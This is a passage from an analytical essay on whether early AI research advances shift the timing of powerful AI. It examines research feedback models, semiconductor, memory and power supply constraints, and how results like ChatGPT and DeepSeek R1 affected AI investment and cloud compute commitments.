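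Economists disagree about how long the gains from faster research keep growing. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a model in which population growth drives long-run growth, more efficient research permanently raises the level of knowledge and output but not their long-run growth rates. The lead would grow for a while and then stop. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) reaches the opposite result for research that relies heavily on capital. More productive research capital produces more ideas, the ideas make the economy grow, and that growth funds more capital, so growth stays permanently higher. Both models describe whole economies, so they can only suggest what might happen inside an AI company.

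AI systems that do AI research would make the feedback stronger. Ord (2026) explains a common way to model this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI systems supply all the research labor, that labor is C × A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing R with C × A in Jones's equation changes the exponent of A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, progress becomes faster than exponential even when compute is constant.

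Ord also gives a formula for how long such a process takes. If the speed of progress depends only on the current level, dA/dt = f(A), then the time needed to get from A₀ to a higher level A₁ is

t = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁

A discovery that raises A from A₀ to mA₀ removes the first part of this integral and leaves the rest unchanged, so the time saved stays the same even when progress is explosive. However, the same discovery can save very different amounts of time depending on when it comes.

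Example – A doubling on an accelerating curve

Suppose f(A) = kA² and the first doubling of A takes five years. The next takes two and a half years, the one after that 15 months, and so on, so A grows without bound as year ten approaches. An idea that doubles A today saves five years, while one that doubles it five years from now saves only two and a half.

No real technology would follow this curve to the end. In each round of improvement, one AI system helps build the next, and Ord argues that following the curve would require the time per round to shrink toward zero. Training a model or making a chip takes some minimum time, which limits how quickly an early advance can lead to further advances.

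Evidence on how strong the feedback is now is weak. METR (2026) mentions two self-reported estimates of how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, about 2 times and about 4 times, and notes that both were reported with strong caveats. Doubling a researcher's productivity also does not necessarily double gA, since experiments may still have to wait for chips.

A change in the growth rate can show up in historical records. According to AI Impacts, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Most of the effect came from this faster growth rather than the first jump in output.

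### Does progress return to its trend?

If most head starts wash out, an unusually large advance should tend to give way to slower progress, until the technology is back on its old trend. If they last, progress should continue from the new level at the usual rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, state the two possibilities as equations for the logarithm of a technology's cost, y:

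- Return to trend: y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)
- Accumulation: y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, and e and n are random shocks. In the first equation, a shock affects only its own year. In the second, each year starts from where the last one ended, so every shock carries over into all later years. For example, if the cost of solar panels usually falls by 10% a year but falls by 30% one year, the first equation predicts that the cost will soon return to its old trend. The second predicts that it will keep falling by about 10% a year from the lower cost.

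Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and solar panels, and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. Starting from various past dates, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. They concluded that the accumulation model forecasts better on average than a fixed trend, especially over short periods.

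They also found that an unusually good year tended to be followed by another good one, whereas Christiano would expect the opposite. But many of the records give average costs for each year, and averaging can create this pattern where none exists.

The results are evidence against the idea that technologies in general are drawn back to a fixed trend. They are weaker evidence about head starts in AI, because most of the records are too short for the standard statistical test that separates the two equations, and they measure costs instead of capabilities. A shock to a chemical's cost may also come from the price of its raw materials, which is unrelated to an early discovery.

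The unpublished AI Impacts work that a commenter described to Christiano tested much the same thing. The group compared two simple pictures:

- An underlying trend depends only on time, and the technologies that people see are scattered around it. A large advance today then says almost nothing about the more distant future.
- There is no underlying trend. Advances of random size arrive at random times and add up, so a large advance today brings later milestones closer.

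Progress reportedly did not seem to slow after a large advance, which fits the second picture. But the commenter's wording leaves some doubt about this result. The commenter first wrote that the group "did not find evidence" that the size of an advance was independent of the time since the last one, then restated this as if the group had found independence.

The commenter urged caution because the data set was small, probably incomplete, and not analyzed with rigorous statistics. Most of the trends were roughly exponential, so a technology whose growth was starting to level off might behave differently. The commenter also cautioned that the group had chosen its two pictures mainly because many people seemed to hold them and they looked easy to check.

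The commenter's best guess was a third picture, in which researchers draw advances from a limited stock and can't draw the same one twice. A head start would then last at first and shrink as the stock ran low, much like the outside discovery of X when there is no fourth idea. The group did not test this picture because its data showed no slowdown.

Neither study could observe what would have happened without a particular discovery. Together they make a fixed trend a poor default assumption, so anyone who claims that a head start washes out needs to show which of these conditions holds:

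| Case | Conditions | Effect on later dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone else finds the idea later | Others find it after h years, and nobody uses the time saved to make other discoveries | Dates before the rediscovery move by at most the smaller of h and d. Later dates do not move. |
| 2a. Nobody else finds it | There is no substitute, and the idea does not make later gains harder to find | Every later date moves by d: 3.3 months in the example, or 7.6 months if compute stops growing and algorithms keep improving threefold a year |
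| 2b. Nobody else finds it, but later gains become harder | Experiment compute keeps growing | Dates move at first, and the effect then fades |
| 3a. The idea displaces another | Both ideas use the same limited experiment budget and are worth the same | Only the order of discoveries changes |
| 3b. The idea comes from outside the budget | Developers use the experiments they save to find something else | Later dates move until the ideas run out |
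| 4a. The idea raises investment | Companies obtain chips that they would not otherwise have had | Some of the gain lasts for as long as they have more chips than they otherwise would, even after a rediscovery |
| 4b. The idea speeds up research | Faster research keeps producing gains at the higher rate | The gain in time grows until others find the idea, and then stays the same |

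## Why the supply of chips, data centers and power is slow to respond

The simple model took the hardware schedule as given. Real suppliers do deliver more when buyers offer more money, but some of them need years to do it. Economists measure their response with the price elasticity of supply:

elasticity = percentage change in quantity supplied ÷ percentage change in price

Supply is inelastic if its elasticity is below 1. At an elasticity of 0, suppliers deliver the same amount whatever buyers pay. Suppliers of AI chips deliver more every year anyway, so the change in quantity has to be the difference between what they deliver at the new price and what they would have delivered at the old one.

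Example – The same price rise after six months and after four years

Suppose AI companies suddenly offer 50% more for chips and keep offering it. Six months later, the existing factories are running a little harder and deliver 5% more than planned, so the elasticity of supply is 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1. Four years later, new factories have opened and deliveries are 75% above the old plan, so the elasticity is 75 ÷ 50 = 1.5.

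The long-run figure is higher because suppliers have time to change more. In six months they can only get more out of their existing buildings and machines, but in four years they can add new ones, train people to run them and persuade their own suppliers to expand.

Inelastic supply can still grow very fast. The AI computing capacity added each quarter, for example, doubles every nine months. At that rate, the latest quarter's chips provide about a fifth of all the capacity ever installed. If suppliers managed to deliver 10% more in one quarter, the world's total would rise by only 2%, which would put it about eight days ahead of schedule.

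### From silicon wafer to finished accelerator

AI accelerators are the processors that do most of the computation in an AI data center. A factory, or "fab", makes many of them at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most leading-edge chips. It names each generation of its technology after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

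TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that building a new fab takes two to three years and ramping up production takes another one to two. He said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new generation of technology, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

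Six months of very strong demand did little to speed up the 3-nanometer fabs TSMC had already planned. In April, TSMC expected new fabs to reach volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. By October, according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), it had narrowed the Arizona date to the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, and left the other two dates unchanged. It had also decided to build one more fab in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028.

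TSMC did find some extra output sooner. It converted 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work, got more wafers out of existing fabs and moved production between generations. It raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth in US dollars from more than 30% in April to 44% by October, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Sales for the year should therefore be at most about 11% higher than the April forecast implied. The increase in the number of chips may be smaller, since higher prices and a more expensive product mix also raise sales.

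TSMC doesn't simply add up its customers' requests when deciding how fast to expand. Wei said in July that he believed each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every customer's chief executive plans aggressively. Customers who want more than TSMC will provide can't quickly switch to another manufacturer. Wei estimated that adopting the new manufacturer's technology, testing designs on it and ramping up production would take about five years.

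The next stage is advanced packaging. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries data between them. Wei told analysts in July that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

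Packaging can expand faster than wafer production. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), which also reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese trade reporting, puts monthly capacity at about 130,000 wafers by the end of 2026 and a planned 260,000 by 2028. These figures are estimates and could be far off. If they are roughly right, packaging capacity will grow by about 40% a year, so new computing capacity can keep doubling every nine months only if each package provides much more computing power.

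The memory in the package is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SK hynix, one of the main manufacturers, told investors in October that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM output through 2029, counting signed contracts and sales under negotiation. Customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects supply to stay tight through 2028 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

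Both companies are expanding, but they say that fabs take time to build and that each new generation of HBM is harder to make. SK hynix expects its M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. It is building the shells of later fabs ahead of schedule, while opening their clean rooms in phases and adjusting machine deliveries to demand (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). With a shell already built, the company can respond faster if demand rises, and it can still slow down if demand falls.

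Customers can stretch the available memory by using shorter stacks, and some are considering stacks of 8 memory chips instead of 12. For example, 960 chips make 80 stacks of 12 or 120 stacks of 8, so the change provides 50% more stacks for accelerators. Each accelerator then has less memory, unless each chip holds more. SK hynix expects higher-capacity chips in its next generation to make up much of the difference.

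The package also needs a substrate, the small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that the supply of high-end substrates is likely to fall short of demand in 2026 and that the gap will probably widen in the next two years. Nvidia is paying three suppliers in advance so that they can raise capacity to 2.5 times its current level within three years. One of them, Unimicron, expects its new lines in Hsinchu to start ramping up in the second quarter of 2027 and to be fully in use by mid-2028. Substrate makers also divide their capacity among several customers, because a factory built for only one could stand idle if that customer's orders fell.

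### From server to electric power

A server manufacturer combines accelerators with ordinary processors (CPUs), networking equipment, storage and cooling, and can't ship a server until all of these parts arrive. AI agents need more CPU work than chatbots do, and Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to divide its wafers between CPUs and accelerators. Some of the other parts of a server therefore compete with accelerators for the same factory space.

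Epoch AI estimates that the building for the servers takes one to three years. The owner, often a cloud company, decides when to build, but local governments can refuse permission and voters can object. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. A developer that moves to another site has to start again with land, permits and power.

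Data centers get power from the grid or from on-site generators, often gas turbines. Before connecting a data center to the grid, the utility and the grid operator must confirm that the network can carry the load, and they may have to build lines and substations. On-site turbines avoid some of that wait, but the developer then needs fuel, permits and a place in the turbine manufacturer's queue. A new power plant takes about as long to build as a fab.

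| Stage | Time to add capacity | Position in 2026 | Who controls expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 2 to 3 years to build a fab, 1 to 2 more to ramp up | Demand exceeds supply | Mainly TSMC |
| Advanced packaging | At least 7 to 9 months for machines | Limits the growth of TSMC's customers | TSMC, with some competitors |
| High-bandwidth memory | Years for a new plant, less for machines in a finished shell | SK hynix has effectively sold its output through 2029 | SK hynix, Samsung and their competitors |
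| Substrates | About 2 to 3 years for the expansions that Nvidia is supporting | Shortfall, likely to widen | Substrate makers, with advance payments from chip companies |
| Servers | As long as the slowest part | CPUs compete with accelerators for wafers | Server makers and parts suppliers |
| Building | 1 to 3 years | Local opposition in parts of the US | Cloud companies, developers and local governments |
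| Power | 2 to 3 years for a new plant | Disputed | Utilities, grid operators and turbine makers |

### Why one bottleneck holds back the rest

An accelerator is useless without memory, and a data center is useless without power. If buyers can't substitute one part for another, the number of working accelerators is

Q = min(W, P, M, S, B, E)

where each letter is the number that one stage could support: wafers, packaging, memory, substrates, buildings and electricity. The smallest number decides the total.

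Example – More memory, but few more accelerators

Suppose there are enough wafers for 110,000 accelerators, packaging for 100,000, memory for 95,000 and enough of everything else. Companies can put 95,000 into service. If memory makers then raise their output by 20%, there is enough memory for 114,000, but companies can put only 100,000 into service, about 5% more than before, because packaging is now the limit.

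An accelerator needs all of its parts, so the supply of working accelerators can respond more slowly than the supply of any single part. Spending more on packaging machines adds few accelerators while memory is scarce. Designers can work around a shortage to some extent, for example by using shorter memory stacks.

### Packaging and memory, or power?

People in the industry disagree about whether chips, data centers or power are scarcest. TSMC says chips are scarcer than power. In January 2026 its management said that the large cloud companies had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that the main bottleneck was TSMC's own wafers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October TSMC had sent its own staff to check construction and power at US data centers. Wei said the results were good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

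SK hynix told investors that it expects the power capacity secured by large cloud companies to more than double in 2027, but DRAM sales to grow by only about 25% in volume. However, AI companies can take a larger share of those sales.

*AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October were more worried about problems outside the chip factories. They said that power and the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding could slow the expansion. A company that has secured power on paper may still have to wait for a substation. When an analyst asked Wei in July about data center delays, he said TSMC tracks the centers' progress down to the racks to make sure its chips do not end up in inventory.

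TSMC and SK hynix benefit from telling investors that customers will be able to use all the chips they supply. But TSMC would lose a lot of money if it built fabs to supply data centers that had no power, so it has good reason to check. The evidence suggests that packaging and memory will limit the large cloud companies more than power does in late 2026. A smaller company, or one that has chosen a difficult site, may have accelerators ready before it has the power to run them.

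How quickly more spending could increase supply depends on which inputs are limiting it. If packaging were the only limit, new machines could relieve it in about a year, but if wafers or power plants were also close to their limits, the same money would achieve little for two or three years.

### What happens when demand jumps

Suppose a discovery makes AI systems more useful, so AI companies want more chips than suppliers can deliver this year. Suppliers can hardly change the quantity, so something other than added supply has to determine who gets the chips.

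Much of the adjustment in the memory market comes through prices. SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year earlier, and its operating profit was 80% of revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The company attributed the higher prices to AI demand (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*).

Example – A rough elasticity for memory

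SK hynix's revenue grew 4.28-fold in a year. If it shipped 25% more memory, its average price rose by a factor of 4.28 ÷ 1.25 = 3.4, or about 240%. The one-year elasticity of supply would then be 25 ÷ 240, or about 0.1.

The 25% is an assumption, and the result could be too high or too low. Part of the growth in shipments would have come without higher prices, which makes the true elasticity lower. But SK hynix also sold more of its expensive products, so the price of any given product rose by less than 240%, which makes the true elasticity higher.

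TSMC relies less on prices to ration its output. Wei said in July that the company would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a much smaller possible rise, at a time when packaging is very scarce. When a supplier charges less than buyers would pay, it has to ration in other ways, and customers who planned with it early have an advantage.

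Long-term contracts also make supply slow to respond. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually last five years and include deposits and an agreed price range. A company that discovers in 2027 that it needs more memory will have to compete for what remains or persuade a contract holder to give some up.

Chip supply also shifts between industries. Wei said in April that high memory prices had softened the market for cheaper phones and personal computers. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew by almost half, while its smartphone revenue grew by about 5%. AI companies can therefore get more chips even when total factory output grows little. This source of extra supply is shrinking, because high-performance computing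 already accounts for 68% of TSMC's revenue.

Buyers within the AI industry also compete with each other for chip manufacturing capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, describes how TSMC adjusted its allocation as orders changed. Amazon's cloud business expanded its chip designs, and its chip unit, Annapurna, received more 3-nanometer capacity. When capacity is tight, giving more to one company can leave less for another.

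### How one company can train more while the world total stands still

A company can act much faster than its suppliers by reallocating the chips it already has or renting more from someone else.

Example – Doubling the chips used for training

In a hypothetical world with 10 million AI chips, Company A has 1 million. It uses half to serve customers, 30% for experiments and 20% for its final training run. It discovers a promising method and wants a much larger training run, so it moves 100,000 chips from experiments to training and rents another 100,000 from other companies.

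| Use | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, serving customers | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Company A, experiments | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Company A, final training | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,000,000 | 8,900,000 |
| World total | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Company A has doubled its training compute without anyone making more chips. If the company had kept dividing its compute the same way and the number of chips doubled every nine months, it would have had to wait nine months for a training run of this size.

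A fixed hardware schedule does not necessarily fix the date of powerful AI. The schedule limits the world's total compute, but the date may depend on how much of that compute one company puts into one model. If a discovery persuades a leading company to concentrate its chips, a more capable model can arrive early even though no supplier has changed its plans.

Company A can't keep moving its own chips into training, though. If it used all of them, it would have five times as many training chips as before, an increase equal to about 21 months of growth in the number of chips. It would then have no chips left to serve customers or run experiments, and any further growth would have to come from new chips or other companies' chips.

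A realistic shift of compute to training is smaller, because training a very large model requires chips with fast connections between them, and some of the chips that serve customers are too old or too far apart. The company also loses the revenue or research that the moved chips supported. Still, companies can move some compute within their research budgets, because final training runs use only a minority of those budgets.

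If every company reacts to the same discovery, renting does not help them as a group, because each rented chip comes from someone else. They can all move chips from serving customers to training, but then users face higher prices, slower service or tighter limits. If they all take chips from experiments, they may find the next method later and lose some of the time they gained from this one.

### For whom the schedule is fixed, and for how long

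| | Next six months | One to two years | Four years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI company | Flexible: it can move its own chips in weeks and rent others | Flexible if it can outbid others or has contracts | Flexible: it can help pay for new factories |
| All AI companies together | Nearly fixed, apart from better use of idle chips | Partly fixed: more packaging, converted machines and chips from other industries | Not fixed |
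| The chip industry as a whole | Nearly fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed: new fabs and memory plants open |

Treating the world's compute supply as fixed is fairly accurate for about six months, a useful approximation for a year, and gradually less accurate after that. Between one and two years out, suppliers can add unplanned capacity through packaging lines and machines in half-finished buildings. They need three to five years to build and ramp up whole factories in response to a discovery.

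The schedule is also easier to delay than to bring forward. SK hynix can postpone putting machines in an empty clean room, but it can't speed up the construction of a building. Wei said the timing of TSMC's Arizona investment would depend on the market. A disappointing year for AI could therefore slow the growth of compute sooner than an exciting year could speed it up.

Whether the hardware schedule can be treated as fixed depends on how much time is left before powerful AI. If a discovery in December 2026 led TSMC to start one more fab immediately, the building would be ready between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029, and full production would follow one to two years later. For someone who expects powerful AI in 2028, that fab would come too late to matter, and it is more important which company has the chips and what it uses them for. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 can't treat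 the schedule as fixed, because a discovery that raises spending on chips would have time to change it.

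## When an early result changes funding and so the hardware schedule

A discovery can change the hardware schedule mainly by leading companies to buy more chips, or to buy them sooner. Companies buy chips because they expect AI to earn them money, and an impressive result can raise how much they expect to earn.

### From a striking result to new capacity

A result affects the hardware schedule through a chain of steps:

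1. A company releases a model that is more useful or cheaper than people expected.
2. Executives and investors revise their forecasts of how much revenue AI will bring in.
3. Companies raise their capital spending (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings.
4. They order more chips and sign contracts for more data centers.
5. Suppliers deliver a little more capacity within a year, and much more once they have built new factories.

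Share prices provide some evidence for the second step. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases of frontier models. Over the five trading days after each release, shares in the companies most exposed to AI beat shares in the least exposed by an average of 1.7 percentage points, or 0.9 after adjusting for other common influences on returns.

For the third step, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares companies' exposure to AI in September 2025 with their capital spending over the next three quarters. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher spent about 9.6% more, controlling for their spending a year earlier. However, investors may have known which companies were already planning large AI projects.

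An early result can fail to change hardware spending for several reasons. Most companies rent AI through cloud services, which may be why *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds little connection between adopting AI and capital spending outside a few technology giants. A handful of companies therefore decide whether to build more computing capacity, and one of the giants, Apple, has invested cautiously.

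More money may also buy few extra chips. By April 2026, the cloud companies were complaining mainly about soaring component costs, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) from Platformonomics, a newsletter that tracks their spending. Any extra chips may not be used for more capable models, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

Example – A 10% rise in spending on chips

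Suppose a result leads companies to spend 10% more on chips than they had planned, and to keep doing so. The table uses the elasticities from the earlier example, 0.1 after six months and 1.5 after four years.

| Time since the result | Price of chips | Chips delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9% higher | 0.9% more |
| 4 years | 4% higher | 6% more |

At first, nearly all the extra money goes into higher chip prices. If the total stock of chips eventually becomes 6% larger than it would have been, and the stock doubles every nine months, it is about three weeks ahead of schedule.

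### The exchange about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few months later, in the discussion of Christiano's defense of his RLHF research, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He thought it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. He thought that ChatGPT had drawn attention because people had not noticed how good language models already were, and that they would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He asked how much total investment Habryka was assuming.

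Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this total varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. A $10 billion contribution from ChatGPT would be 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product so far.

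Christiano had not realized that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. Against that total, $10 billion was a rise of 2% to 5%, which he said he would probably accept. They then converted their views into time:

| Who estimated it | What happened | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Investment is 2% to 5% higher for one year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | Investment stays 2% to 5% higher | 1 to 2 weeks |
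| Christiano | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, counting all effects | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, counting all effects | 8 to 16 weeks |

If a lasting 2% to 5% rise in funding bought 2% to 5% more compute, dates would move by three to seven days in the simple model with 12-fold annual growth in effective compute. That is slightly less than Christiano's estimate. Money also pays for researchers, which may account for the difference.

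Habryka's estimate was larger for three reasons. He expected much of the new money to go directly toward building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and guessed that this made the money three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. He thought it would add to total investment instead of replacing other spending. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies far more intense, which raises the average effect.

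He was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about the lost weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI companies, and thought governments would find it harder to regulate AI once both had committed to it. Another participant replied that large companies often support regulation that burdens their smaller competitors. Christiano, too, suggested that new people entering the field might matter more than the change in dates.

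The two also disagreed about how much of this was due to RLHF. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks by his estimate. Christiano, who thought training on good example answers would have worked nearly as well, gave more credit to the chat interface and public access.

### What spending since 2023 says about the guesses

The combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $448 billion in 2025, according to Voronoi. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts the growth at 70% a year, driven by AI. ("Hyperscalers" are the largest cloud companies.)

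At that rate, $10 billion is a small amount of time. Moving all five companies' spending forward by one week would have added about $4.6 billion to their 2025 total. This makes it possible to compare the two men's estimates with what companies actually spent:

| Shift in spending | Extra spending in 2025 | Share of the increase since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 weeks (Christiano) | $5 billion to $18 billion | 2% to 6% |
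| 8 to 16 weeks (Habryka) | $35 billion to $67 billion | 12% to 24% |

The comparison probably understates what each estimate implies, because moving investment forward by a week should bring powerful AI forward by less than a week. Even so, Habryka's $10 billion no longer looks excessive, since Christiano's own range implies a sum of that size in 2025 from five companies alone.

The figures can't show who was right about the weeks. Epoch AI fits its growth trend only to data after the second quarter of 2023, so the trend can't show what changed when ChatGPT was released. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds a sharp change in the technology giants' investment beginning in 2023, but GPT-4 came out that March, and either release could have caused the change.

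If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have had the same effect, ChatGPT moved investment forward by at most three and a half months. Habryka's upper estimate would then be slightly too high, and the rest of his range would be right only if almost every company had used the extra time to commit money.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reduced its capital spending in 2023 for the first time, according to Platformonomics (2025). Its spending rose again in 2024. A lag like this favors a smaller estimate, although Google and Microsoft may have reacted faster.

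### DeepSeek and the price of efficiency

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones, and charged far less for it. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, though outside analysts questioned the figures. Between January 24 and 27, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, 2025).

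In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) attributes the fall to lower expected demand for chips. Investors reasoned that if developers could build and run a frontier model for a fraction of the usual cost, they would need fewer chips than planned. Semiconductor shares as a whole fell by 9%, while Amazon's and Meta's rose slightly. Taboga warns that the fall coincided with an earnings season, so R1 may not have caused all of it.

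Whether a more efficient model lowers or raises the demand for compute depends on how customers respond to a lower price. Suppose it needs 1/m as much compute for each task, and the price of a task falls in proportion. If the elasticity of demand is ε (the size of the response, ignoring its sign), customers ask for m^ε times as many tasks, and total compute changes by a factor of

m^ε ÷ m = m^(ε−1)

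For a tenfold gain, total compute halves if ε is 0.7 and doubles if ε is 1.3. The doubling is an example of the Jevons paradox. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a 50% cut in the price of AI and finds an elasticity above 1. That result depends on the simulation's assumptions about customers, so actual spending is better evidence.

Spending rose after R1. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent 66% more in 2025 than in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of American developers' closed models grew almost 40-fold, although those models lost market share.

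The investors who sold Nvidia because they expected lower demand were therefore wrong, at least over the following year and a half. It is harder to show that R1 raised spending. The 66% increase is close to the trend of 70% a year since GPT-4, and reasoning models and agents, which use many more tokens per task, were spreading anyway. Bogaart and colleagues also say that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. When customers are already waiting for capacity, a more efficient model mostly lets providers serve more of them with the same chips.

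After DeepSeek, the savings in compute did not visibly slow the growth of hardware. Safety researchers therefore can't count on companies buying fewer chips when a method saves compute, which would have offset part of the acceleration.

Investors' response also depends on what they learn from a result. When another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at close to frontier prices, Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%, while shares in Zhipu AI, a competing Chinese developer, fell 35%. Taboga's explanation is that K3 was news about competition between developers, whereas R1 had been news about the cost of AI.

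### How much money companies have already committed

Capital spending in 2026 is far above its level when Habryka and Christiano made their guesses. In February, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $630 billion for the year (Angelo, 2026). By October, their plans had reached $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Budgets can therefore rise within a year, although some of the money goes to higher component prices.

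Forecasts for 2027 depend on which companies they include. Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion from the same four. DIGITIMES's *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026) gives a forecast of about $1.17 trillion for cloud companies. S&P Global Ratings adds Oracle and SpaceX to the four and expects more than $1.3 trillion, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

AI developers have made very long commitments too. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of future purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, in a November filing for its stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company expects to incur about half by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes'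 *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

These sums overlap with the cloud companies' spending, so adding the two would count some money twice. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, for example, and Google can spend that income on the chips and buildings Anthropic will use.

### Why contracts make the schedule rigid

Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity. It pays only as the providers deliver that capacity, and if it spends less with Google than it promised, it owes the difference. A disappointing year would therefore give Anthropic little reason to leave the chips idle, since doing so would save almost nothing.

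The same contracts limit how much an exciting result can change the hardware schedule, because the cloud companies, like the memory makers, have promised much of their future capacity to particular customers. Google has itself committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies.

Some agreements are more flexible. Anthropic's deals with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, are largely cancelable with 90 days' notice, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the obligations, about a quarter of the total at the time, carry conditions or termination rights. If Anthropic canceled, another company could rent the chips.

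A contract also depends on the customer's ability to pay. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it needs to keep growing or raise more money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange compute years before it knows its revenue, and that it plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

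### What a funding downturn would do

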